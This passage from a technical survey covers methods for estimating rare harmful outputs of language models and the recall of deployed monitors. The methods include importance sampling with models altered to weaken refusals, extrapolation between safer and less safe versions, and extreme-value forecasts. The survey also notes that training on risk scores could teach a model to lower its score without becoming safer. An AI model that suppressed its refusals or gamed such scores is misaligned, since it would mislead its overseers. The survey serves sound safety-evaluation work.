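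Angell and colleagues create the altered model by adjusting the target's internal activity, for example by weakening a signal associated with refusals. They then keep it close to the target by mixing and switching. Mixing blends the two models' probabilities for each token. In a half-and-half blend, every token has at least half the probability that the target gives it, so no token can more than double the weight. Doubling could still compound over a long reply, so they also use switching, in which the blend writes only the first few tokens and the target writes the rest. The target's tokens have a ratio of 1, so they leave the weight unchanged. If the switch comes after five tokens, a half-and-half blend limits the weight to 2⁵ = 32.

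Switching early works well when the opening words determine whether a reply is harmful. In one of the paper's examples, the refusal starts with "I can't provide" and the harmful reply with "I can provide". Switching early would help less when the harm is a dangerous dose in the middle of an otherwise normal medical answer, because the safe and dangerous answers may begin the same way.

A stronger alteration produces more harmful replies but also more uneven weights. To find a good compromise, Angell and colleagues draw replies under many random settings and weight the harmful ones so that they represent the target's own harmful replies. They then choose the settings that give those replies the highest average log probability. They do this on 10% of the requests and use the chosen settings for the rest. In their comparison, these settings gave the lowest error for every model, but the search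 can't adjust the altered model to produce a kind of harm that never appeared in the trial replies.

### When the altered model rarely produces one kind of harm

Suppose the target's harmful replies are of two kinds, and the alteration makes only one of them common.

| Kind of harm | Probability in target | Probability in altered model | Weight | Expected finds in 500 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
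| A | 0.00004 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 100 |
| B | 0.00006 | 0.00001 | 6 | 0.005 |

In 199 runs out of 200, the team finds about 100 cases of A and none of B. It estimates the rate at 0.00004, with a 95% interval from about 0.000033 to 0.000047. The true rate is 0.0001, more than twice the top of that interval. In the remaining run, one case of B adds 6/500 to the estimate, making it about 120 times too high. The average over all runs is correct, but almost every run produces an underestimate with a misleadingly narrow interval.

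Taking half of the draws from the target itself would keep the weight of B below 2 and prevent the wild overestimate. Even then, fewer than one in 50 runs of 500 draws would include a case of B.

Both errors occur with real models. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often versions of the model Qwen3-8B wrote insecure code. On one task, they counted 21 failures by direct sampling, a rate of about 1 in 8,000. None of those 21 programs appeared among the altered model's failures. The importance sampling estimate was 1.3% of the directly measured rate, and the top of its 95% interval was only 2% of that rate. On another task, the estimate was 11 times too high because a rare failure was sampled once and had a huge weight. The direct count there included only five failures, so the size of that overestimate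 is uncertain.

### Results on 313 harmful requests

Angell and colleagues first measured how much harm ordinary testing misses. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them, without using any tricks to get around refusals. For each request, they collected one greedy answer, generated by always picking the most probable next token, and 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A judge model scored every answer.

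| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with any harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples.

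The last column depends heavily on the judge, because one false alarm in 10,000 replies is enough to count a request. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies would count 63% of requests even if the model never produced a harmful reply. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests the judge makes far fewer mistakes than that, at least on replies like Olmo's, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

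Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and 500 draws were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The reduction was much larger in the toy example (2,500-fold), where all the weights were equal and the harm was very rare. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in replies to innocent questions. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, with a larger advantage for flattery, which was rarer.

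These comparisons test the method only at rates that direct sampling can measure. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 samples contained no harm, and the direct estimates are imprecise for rare harms. Ten harmful outputs in 10,000 samples, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. For one request, they estimate Phi-4's rate at 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by counting. The method could also produce an estimate that low if it missed the main kind of harm.

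Small changes in wording can also greatly change the estimated rate. Another language model wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and some changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B's rate for one question about spreading xenophobia rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. In a direct check with 100 replies per request, the original wording produced harmful replies for 11% of requests, and the paraphrase with the highest estimate did so for 61%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model responds when other people ask for the same thing.

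### Sampling only from the original model

Another way to reach rare replies is to keep the target unchanged and spend more samples on its unusual beginnings. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do this in four steps:

1. Start many replies with the target model, all with equal weights.
2. Pause at intervals, and group the unfinished replies by the model's internal state or by how harmful they look so far.
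3. Copy replies in small groups and drop some from large ones until the groups are about the same size. Keep each group's total weight unchanged.
4. Continue all the replies, and at the end add up the weights of the harmful ones.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 unfinished replies look like refusals and ten do not. After step 3, each group has 500 replies, and each reply in the second group has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002. The team can now explore 500 continuations of the unusual beginnings instead of ten.

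The estimate is unbiased however the team forms the groups, but the team still needs useful groups. In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text 12.4 times per million. Each run used 14,336 replies, and random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. The grouping with the most accurate average gave 12.5 per million over 40 runs, compared with 16.7 for the method of Angell and colleagues. The spread between runs was about 21 per million for that grouping and 37 for Angell and colleagues' method, so a single run of either was unreliable.

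Liu and colleagues also report smaller errors than the altered-model method on harmful requests to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. That comparison is weak because, for disinformation, the altered model produced harm in 2.3% of replies, compared with 2.6% for the target. A test using an altered model that is no more prone to harm than the target can't show how much importance sampling gains from a good altered model.

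The stronger result is that, in one test, the better versions of weighted ensemble sampling stayed accurate when the definition of harm changed. The researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from 44 to 289 per million. Using the replies already sampled, these versions came within about 2% of the true rate, while the altered-model method estimated 121 per million. The altered model had been chosen to suit the old definition, so it rarely produced replies that only the new one counted as harmful. This matters because experts often refine their categories as they read. A team that changes the definition should choose a new altered model or use a method that samples from the target model.

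### Estimating a rate without seeing the failure

Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier studied whether a team could estimate a failure's rate without producing the failure at all. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, they called the general problem low probability estimation. They studied rare inputs rather than rare replies. Their models had one to four layers and always chose the most probable token. The "failure" was choosing one particular token after a random string. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to measure true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

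One approach, importance sampling over inputs, searched for strings that made the model produce the token. The other, activation extrapolation, could give an estimate without finding such a string. Its best version recorded the model's final internal state for ordinary inputs, split each state into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 recorded states into about 4 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these artificial states that led to the token.

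Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat direct sampling. But Wu and Hilton point out that a search for inputs that produce an output can fail even when the output's probability is easy to calculate. If a model computed a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code for its input), nobody could find an input that gives a chosen code, but that code's probability would be easy to calculate.

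Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The earlier comparison had partly hidden this because it used the true probabilities, which a real team wouldn't have, to adjust each method's estimates. Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method that moves step by step through the space of internal states towards the failure. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better than combining parts of states on two of the three models and almost tied with it on the third. When underestimates counted much more, combining parts could do better because it tended to overestimate. A team that most fears missing a danger might therefore prefer combining parts, even though it is more biased.

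### Extrapolating between model versions

Developers usually have several versions of a model, and failures that are rare in one may be common in another. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend the token scores of the original model and a less safe version. A setting α runs from 0 for the less safe version to 1 for the original. They measure the rate of harmful replies at several values of α where such replies are common enough to count, then extend the trend to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

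They found that the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line once the rate is below 50%. Suppose 100 replies at each setting give these results:

| Setting α | Harmful replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 32 | 32% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2% |
| 1.0 | Not tested | about 0.13% (extrapolated) |

The rate falls fourfold at each step of 0.1, so two more steps take it from 2% to 0.125%. Extrapolating this way is risky when the counts are small. If chance had produced four finds instead of two at 0.8, a straight-line fit would have given about 0.45%.

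Among requests that produced no harmful reply in 100 attempts, this method matched direct sampling at separating those that produced harm at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never did, and it used up to 30 times fewer replies. This task is easier than estimating each request's exact rate of harm. The method also beat importance sampling, but Pernice and Aranguri drew those samples from the less safe version alone, without the mixing and switching that keep weights stable.

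Reichherzer and colleagues developed a version that needs only one labelled batch. They compare a model before and after safety training to work out how the training changed each token's probability, then apply that change in reverse until failures are common. They use a scan that needs no labels to help choose how far to go. They then label about 1,000 outputs at that setting, which matches the label budget in the running example.

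The same batch gives both the failure rate and its slope. For each failing output y, the token probabilities show how quickly its own probability changes with the setting α. The average over all the failures is the slope of the log rate:

d log P/dα = average of d log p_α(y)/dα over failing outputs y.

If the measured rate is 12%, the slope is 1.5 per unit, and the version of interest is five units away, the estimate is 0.12 × e^(−7.5), or about 7 in 100,000. A slope of 1.35 would roughly double the estimate, because an error in the slope has a larger effect the farther away the version is.

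Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates, which went down to a few in 100,000. On the two tasks where importance sampling had failed badly, extrapolation gave 1.31 and 0.86 times the measured rate. Extrapolation works better there because the altered model's failures can reveal the trend even if they are not the ones the target usually produces. But different kinds of failure may not follow the same trend. On the task where importance sampling had been 11 times too high, both methods gave estimates that were far too low for a version of the model trained slightly longer. Extrapolation gave 12% of the measured rate and importance sampling 4%. When the altered model produced nearly all of the target's kinds of failure, importance sampling was usually closer, and extrapolation once overestimated fivefold.

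A team can calculate both estimates from the same labels. A large gap between them is a warning, but both can be far too low, as they were for the version trained slightly longer. The team can also use the labels for the model both before and after safety training, because whether an output is harmful does not depend on which version wrote it. All these tests used short pieces of code that a program could check, so they don't show how well the method would work on long answers that need an expert's judgement.

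### Forecasting from evaluation to deployment

The methods for rare replies estimate rates for requests the team already has. After release, a model receives many more requests, and some may be much more likely to cause harm than any in the evaluation. Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous the worst of these requests will be.

They first estimate the probability of harm for each evaluation request, even if none has yet produced a harmful reply. They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

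log(share of requests scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores, then extend the line to rarer requests. On this line, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the line puts the worst request in 100 at a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 at 10⁻⁶. Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the forecast is that it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase.

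| Number of requests | Forecast for the worst request | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴·⁵ | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻³·⁴ | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻²·⁵ | 1 in 340 |

The same line can also help estimate the chance of at least one harmful reply across all requests, 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). This chance can be high even if no single request is very dangerous. If each of 10,000 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 63%.

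The main tests used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests from samples of 100 to 1,000. In tests of other risks, it also made forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as the evaluation contained. When forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all sizes. The average error was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts missed by a very large margin. The method underestimated the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

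Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a model can calculate without writing any replies. But real harm can take many forms. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were still accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the test took over a million replies. Importance sampling could estimate the probabilities with less computation.

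Angell and colleagues tried a related forecast with their own estimates. They split 7,725 paraphrased requests at random, used 30% to predict the worst risk among the rest, and found that the predictions agreed well with the estimates. This was an easier test than forecasting for new users, because a random split puts paraphrases of almost every original request in both groups.

### How the forecast can go wrong

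*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast's error into parts, one of which comes from assigning a rarity to each of the highest scores. With 999 evaluation requests, the method treats the highest score as 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest as 1 in 100, a tenfold gap. Their true rarities, averaged on a logarithmic scale, are about 1 in 1,800 and 1 in 105, a gap of about 17 times. The method therefore makes risk appear to rise faster with the number of requests than it does, and tends to overestimate it. Because the forecast also has other errors, this tendency is not a reliable safety margin.

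Another part of the forecast's error depends on how the highest scores rise. The forecast is too high if they rise more slowly than a straight line and too low if they rise faster.

The most dangerous error occurs when the evaluation lacks a rare kind of request. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 asks for medical advice in a language where the model's safety training is weak, and each such request has a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer. An evaluation of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while 100,000 real requests would contain about ten. For the worst of those 100,000 requests, the table forecasts a 1 in 2,400 chance of a harmful answer, which is about 120 times too low. Fitting the line more carefully can't help, because the scores on common requests contain no information about the missing kind.

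On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. A failure meant starting a reply with an offensive word, which is much simpler than most harms. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. These underestimates matter more for safety than the general tendency to overestimate, because the prompts came from real users.

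Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model, instead of changing the forecast, so that its highest risk scores follow the line more closely. They add limits to stop the training from making the model riskier. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Training on the risk score could teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by moving the harm later in its reply. The training requests also have to include the rare kinds, so the method can't correct for a kind of harm that nobody has collected.

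### Access, judge models and expert checks

An outside tester who can only send requests and read replies can't use most of these methods. Importance sampling requires the exact probability of each reply under both models, and altering the target in the way described above requires access to its internal workings. Extrapolation between versions requires token probabilities from two related models. Weighted ensemble sampling requires pausing and copying unfinished replies, and its best versions also use the model's internal state. The forecasting method requires less access because a team can estimate each request's probability by repeated sampling, but that takes many replies. Weighting can also improve estimates from logged traffic, where the team chooses which stored outputs to label instead of altering a model.

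Few published tests cover models that reason at length before answering or hold long conversations. Angell and colleagues give formulas for both cases, but their experiments tested neither. The weights are more likely to become uneven as outputs get longer. Deliberately producing severe failures can also be dangerous, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, especially if the model can take actions as well as write text.

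Nearly all the tests on open-ended replies rely on a judge model, whose mistakes can outnumber the harmful replies. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safety in models that process audio, people checked a judge's verdicts on 500 replies. The judge missed three of the 186 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. In all 43, the model had refused and then added related but harmless information. If the judge also wrongly flagged 14% of safe replies from a model whose true rate of harmful replies was 1 in 10,000, direct sampling would overestimate that rate more than 1,000-fold. Errors by experts would limit the accuracy further.

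Experts can correct for false alarms by labeling a small number of flagged replies. They should choose replies with probability proportional to weight, because a reply with ten times the weight contributes ten times as much to the estimate. If they label 50 replies this way and confirm that 40 are harmful, the corrected rate is 80% of the original estimate, give or take about six percentage points. As in red-teaming, they also need to label some replies that the judge passed.

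With 1,000 labels, experts could check all 500 sampled replies to each of two requests, without a judge model. Spread over all 313 requests, the same budget would allow only about three labels per request. A team testing that many requests would have to combine the flagged replies and estimate one correction for the judge model's errors across the whole set, although the judge may make more mistakes on some subjects than others.

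## Measuring what a deployed monitor misses

Developers often run a monitor on a deployed language model, software that scores stored outputs and flags the ones most likely to be harmful. Experts can measure the monitor's precision by labelling a random sample of the flagged outputs. Recall is much harder to measure, because the harmful outputs the monitor missed are scattered among all the outputs it didn't flag.

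Suppose a monitor flags the 1,000 highest-scored outputs in a pool of one million. As in the earlier plan for the keyword filter, experts judge a random 300 of them and a random 700 of the other 999,000. They find 60 harmful outputs in the first group and none in the second. Overall, 6% of the labelled outputs are harmful, but this is far too high as an estimate for the whole pool because each flagged output had a 30% chance of being labelled and each of the others had less than a 0.1% chance.

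### Dividing by the chance of selection

The remedy is to divide each find by the chance that the team would select it. If πᵢ is that chance for output i, and yᵢ is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if not, the estimated number of harmful outputs is

T = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the labelled outputs.

Output i enters the sum with probability πᵢ and then adds yᵢ/πᵢ, so it adds yᵢ on average. The sum over the whole pool therefore equals the true total on average. This method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, works however badly the monitor scores outputs, as long as the team knows every πᵢ and none is zero. Highest-risk querying fails this condition because outputs below the cut-off have no chance of selection.

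In the example, each harmful output found among the flagged outputs counts as 1/0.3, or 3.33, so the 60 found represent 200 harmful outputs. The estimated rate is 0.02%, or 1/300 of the simple average.

When a team samples at random within groups, or strata, the same formula becomes

T = Σ Nₕ kₕ/nₕ,

where group h has Nₕ outputs, nₕ labels and kₕ finds. Here that is 1,000 × 60/300 + 999,000 × 0/700 = 200. All 200 are in the flagged group, so the estimated recall is 100%.

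That estimate is unbiased but nearly useless. The flagged group contains 200 harmful outputs, give or take 38, but by the rule of three, the rest of the pool could hold up to about 4,300 more, so recall could be from about 4% to 100%. If the monitor had missed 500 harmful outputs, its recall would be 29%, yet 70% of audits like this one would find none of them. If one of the 700 outputs sampled from the rest of the pool had been harmful, it would have counted as 1,427 harmful outputs and cut the estimated recall to 12%.

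### Moving labels between the groups

The table shows what other ways of dividing the 1,000 labels would achieve, assuming that a fifth of the flagged outputs are harmful and that the experts find no harmful outputs among the rest.

| Labels on flagged outputs | Labels on the rest | Error in the flagged total | Most that the rest could hold | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | ±74 | 3,300 | 6% |
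| 300 | 700 | ±38 | 4,300 | 4% |
| 700 | 300 | ±16 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0 | None | No useful limit | Unknown |

Moving labels to the unflagged outputs helps only a little. To show that recall is at least 50%, experts would have to label about 15,000 unflagged outputs and find none dangerous.

The error in the estimated total is smallest when each group's share of the labels is proportional to

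Nₕ √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)),

where pₕ is the harmful share of the group. For the flagged group this is 1,000 × 0.4 = 400. If the rest holds 100 harmful outputs, its value is about 10,000, and only 38 of the 1,000 labels should go to flagged outputs. A split of 300 and 700 is close to ideal only if the rest holds a single harmful output.

### Recall on Reddit

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the word. Wei, Zufall and Jia, in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, argue that platforms should report precision and recall instead of literal accuracy. They tested a ten-keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. It classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

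To measure recall with fewer labels, they divide the comments that remain visible into groups:

1. Score every visible comment with a separate classifier, and split the comments into equal-sized groups by score.
2. Label a small pilot sample from each group.
3. Use the pilot results to estimate the best division of labels, and label more comments where needed.
4. Combine the groups with the stratified formula.

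A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because the estimate uses only labels assigned by people. In step 3, Wei and colleagues add two imaginary comments, one toxic and one harmless, to each group's results. Without them, a group in which no toxic comments had been found would have an estimated rate of zero and would get no more labels.

They tried this method on personal attacks in six Reddit forums, with 50 pilot labels in each of eight groups. They calculated that it would need 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling to estimate the share of attacks among visible comments to within 20%. For the political news forum, it would need 1,033 labels instead of 1,401. In simulations on the news comments, the best settings saved up to half of the labels.

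Moderators' recall ranged from about 10% in the politics forum to 84% in a legal advice forum. These figures are upper limits because Wei and colleagues had to assume that every comment the moderators removed was a personal attack. The published margins of error are also too small. For the politics forum, they estimated from 400 labels that 7% of visible comments were attacks, give or take 0.6 percentage points. Their own sample-size calculation implies a margin of about two points, which would put recall between roughly 8% and 13%.

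Attacks made up at least 1.5% of the visible comments in every forum. To estimate a rate p to within 20% of its true value, random sampling needs about 96(1 − p)/p labels, which is 480,000 labels at a rate of 1 in 5,000. The pilot would also be less useful at that rate, because nearly every group would have no attacks among its first 50 labeled comments, and the imaginary comments would then make most groups look equally risky.

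### When reviewers can stop looking

Lawyers face a similar problem when they have to hand over every relevant document from a large collection before a trial. They can use active learning to find these documents, but they have to decide when they have found enough. Several batches without a relevant document don't prove that they have, because the classifier may only have run out of documents it can recognize, as with the hidden attack family in the intrusion example.

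An elusion test gives better evidence. Reviewers label a random sample of the documents they were going to leave unread. If they have found F relevant documents and want a recall of at least R, they can afford to miss

M = F(1 − R)/R.

If reviewers label a random sample of about 3N/M of their N unread documents and find none relevant, they can be 95% confident that they have missed no more than M relevant documents. Suppose they have found 900 relevant documents, have 100,000 left unread and want 80% recall. They can miss at most 225, so they need a sample of about 1,330 with no relevant documents. In the pool of model outputs, the flagged group holds 200 harmful outputs, so 80% recall allows at most 50 misses among the other 999,000. Confirming that would take a sample of about 60,000 with no harmful outputs.

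Reviewers who run a fresh test after each batch and stop at the first pass risk stopping too early. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing when it should fail, so over ten independent tests, the chance of stopping too early could reach 40%. Reviewers can keep the overall chance to at most 5% by planning the number of tests in advance and dividing the 5% among them. For ten tests, each sample then has to be about 1.8 times as large.

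### How Pinterest measures harmful views

Instead of using a few groups, a team can give every item its own chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has done this every day for over a year. They estimate the share of all views that went to content breaking a given rule, so an item seen a million times counts a million times as much as one seen once. Each day works like this:

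1. Collect every item that users viewed that day, with its number of views and a risk score from an existing safety model.
2. Draw a sample in which each item's chance is proportional to views × score. Give items without a score a typical one, so that new content can still be selected.
3. Have a language model label each sampled item against the written policy.
4. Weight the labels to estimate the share of views.
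5. Send a random part of the sample to people, to check the language model's labels.

In step 4, the number of views cancels out. An item with C views and score s counts for C in the total but is Cs times as likely to be drawn, so each draw gets a weight of 1/s. The estimate is

share of views = Σ(yᵢ/sᵢ) / Σ(1/sᵢ).

Suppose a day's sample has 400 items with a score of 0.5, of which 20 break the rule, and 600 items with a score of 0.01, of which none do. The simple average is 2%. The weighted estimate is 40/(800 + 60,000), or 0.07%. If one of the low-scored items had broken the rule, it would have added 100 to the numerator and raised the estimate to 0.23%.

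Using risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, so Dobi and colleagues use a simulation to show how using the scores affects precision. They simulated 10,000 labels from a pool where 0.5% of items broke the rule, and raised the risk score to different powers before multiplying it by views.

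| Power of the score | Violating items in the sample | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 0.5% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.0 |
| 2 | Not given | About 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 |

The last row has ten times as many finds as the second row, but its estimate is much less precise. With a power of 4, an item scored 0.9 is 6,561 times as likely to be drawn as one scored 0.1 with the same number of views. A few low-scored items then get very large weights and dominate the estimate. Enrichment is therefore a poor guide to how well a sample estimates a rate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the lowest power that yields enough violating items, and Pinterest uses 1.

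The weights also keep the estimate accurate on average when the safety model becomes outdated. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores much less informative, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, but the interval became 63% wider. If the labels are right, a trend in the measured rate should therefore reflect a real change rather than a change in the scores.

Pinterest uses 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area, far more than most expert teams could produce. This is enough to detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in the weekly average. The system measures posts rather than a language model's outputs, but a developer could apply the same weights to stored outputs, counting each one once.

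### When the language model labels wrongly

Weighting corrects for the choice of items but not for wrong labels. If the labelling model has recall R and wrongly flags a share F of harmless items, the measured rate is

measured rate = Rp + F(1 − p),

where p is the true rate. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a true rate of 0.1%, a labeller with 90% recall and a false alarm rate of 0.1% gives a measured rate 90% too high. At 1 in 5,000, the measured rate would be 0.118%, nearly six times the true one.

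Solving for p gives a correction known as Rogan–Gladen:

p = (measured rate − F)/(R − F).

Pinterest applies the correction only when F exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate or when checks show a bias large enough to look like a real trend. To estimate R and F, it draws items for human checking using the same known selection probabilities as the main sample. The model may make more mistakes on risky or popular content, so a set of convenient examples would give the wrong error rates.

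At very low base rates, this correction takes too many expert labels. If F is 0.1%, experts who check 1,000 harmless outputs will see about one false alarm. One false alarm in 1,000 is compatible with any F from 0.003% to 0.56%, a range far wider than the 0.02% the team wants to measure.

Checking a sample of the flagged outputs, as with the judge models in the previous section, takes far fewer labels. In a pool of one million with 200 harmful outputs, the same labeller would flag 180 harmful outputs and about 1,000 harmless ones. If experts judged a random 300 of those 1,180, they would estimate that about 180 were harmful, give or take 40. Finding the 20 that the labeller missed would still require searching the unflagged outputs.

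### Combining model labels with expert labels

Prediction-powered inference is a general way to use many cheap labels without inheriting their bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average of the model's labels over the whole pool, then correct it with a small random sample that experts have also labelled:

rate = average model label + average of (expert label − model label).

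The second average, taken over the expert sample, estimates the model's bias. The result is correct on average for any model, and precise if the model's errors are small compared with the variation in the labels.

For rare harms, even a very good model may not meet that condition. The labeller in the last example makes about 1,020 mistakes in a pool with 200 harmful outputs. With 1,000 random expert labels, the estimate would be 0.118% if the experts found none of these mistakes and −0.082% if they found two false alarms. Using the expert labels alone would give a smaller error on average.

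A later version avoids this by giving the model's labels less influence when they are less informative. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that the most a team can save depends on the correlation ρ between the model's labels and the true ones. With a very large pool, the share of expert labels saved is ρ². For rare harms, this is approximately

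share of labels saved ≈ recall × precision.

The labeller agrees with the truth on 99.9% of outputs, but its recall is 90% and its precision is 15%, so it saves only about 14% of the expert labels. Dorner and colleagues also show that high agreement doesn't guarantee large savings, and prove that a judge model no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of expert labels. For rare harms, if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are harmful outputs, at least half of the outputs it flags are harmless. Its precision is then at most 50%, so it can't save more than half the labels. In their experiments on general knowledge and chat tests, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

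The limit applies when experts label a random sample. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let the team choose which items experts label. If f(x) is the model's label for output x and π(x) is the chance of sending x to an expert, each output contributes

f(x) + (y − f(x))/π(x)

if an expert labels it, and f(x) if not. Averaging over the pool gives an unbiased rate. The error is smallest when π(x) is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on outputs like x, so experts should see more of the outputs where the model is likely to be wrong.

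In the example, this rule assigns about 200 labels to the 1,180 flagged outputs and 800 to the rest. This reduces the standard error of the estimated total from about 450 with random sampling to about 170. Random sampling would need nearly seven times as many labels to match that. But to split the labels this way, the team would need to know that the labeller missed about 20 outputs. If the team trusted the labeller more and assigned 900 labels to the flagged outputs and 100 to the rest, the standard error would return to about 450.

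Zrnic and Candès measured the savings on three data sets. The table shows how many fewer labels their method needed for equally precise results.

| Quantity estimated | Compared with expert labels alone | Compared with model labels and random expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | Over 85% | About 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | Over 70% | About 25% |
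| Link between age and income | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Link between two properties of proteins | Over 75% | 20% to 25% |

None of these studies was about rare events, and the gains depend on a good model. When Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only ten responses, using its uncertainty to choose which labels to collect was worse than choosing at random. When they retrained it after every 100 new responses, the method needed 30% to 35% fewer labels than random choice.

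A model's confident mistakes cause the most trouble because they have a tiny chance of selection and get a huge weight if selected. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with random selection, which limits the weights just as mixing an altered model with the target does. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) also warns that poor uncertainty scores lead to noisy estimates and wide intervals. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, learn how to turn such scores into selection chances instead of using them directly. More adaptation does not always help. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu (2026) chose each item in turn from those remaining in the pool. This usually did better than the earlier method that retrains as labels arrive, but simpler methods were more efficient in some comparisons.

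Another approach, used in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), is to restrict the judge model's recall and false alarm rate to a plausible range suggested by data. This makes the estimate more precise, especially when expert labels are scarce, but introduces a small bias.

The usual confidence intervals for these methods can fail when misses are rare. They estimate the error from the mistakes in the sample, so a type of mistake that doesn't appear there adds nothing to the interval. Suppose the labeller had missed 1,000 harmful outputs instead of 20. If experts labelled 800 of the unflagged outputs, they would have a 45% chance of seeing none of the misses. In that case, they would estimate about 180 harmful outputs, give or take 140, when the true number was 1,180. A team should also report the rule-of-three upper limit on misses among the unflagged outputs, which is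 about 3,700 in this example.

### Reusing labels from active learning

Teams that already have labels from an active learning loop may want to use them to measure how well a model performs. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show how to do this when each choice depends on earlier answers. The chances of selection change after every label, and items already labelled can't be chosen again. For the mth of M labels from a pool of N, they multiply the model's error on that item by

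v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is the chance that the item had of being chosen at that step. With random selection, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. When the pool is much larger than the number of labels, an item chosen with half its random chance gets a weight of about 2. The average of the weighted errors is an unbiased estimate of the average error over the pool.

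Every unlabelled item must have some chance of being selected at each step. Ordinary uncertainty sampling breaks this rule because it always takes the highest-scoring item. Farquhar and colleagues suggest drawing items at random with chances that rise with their scores, or taking the highest-scoring item most of the time and a random one otherwise.

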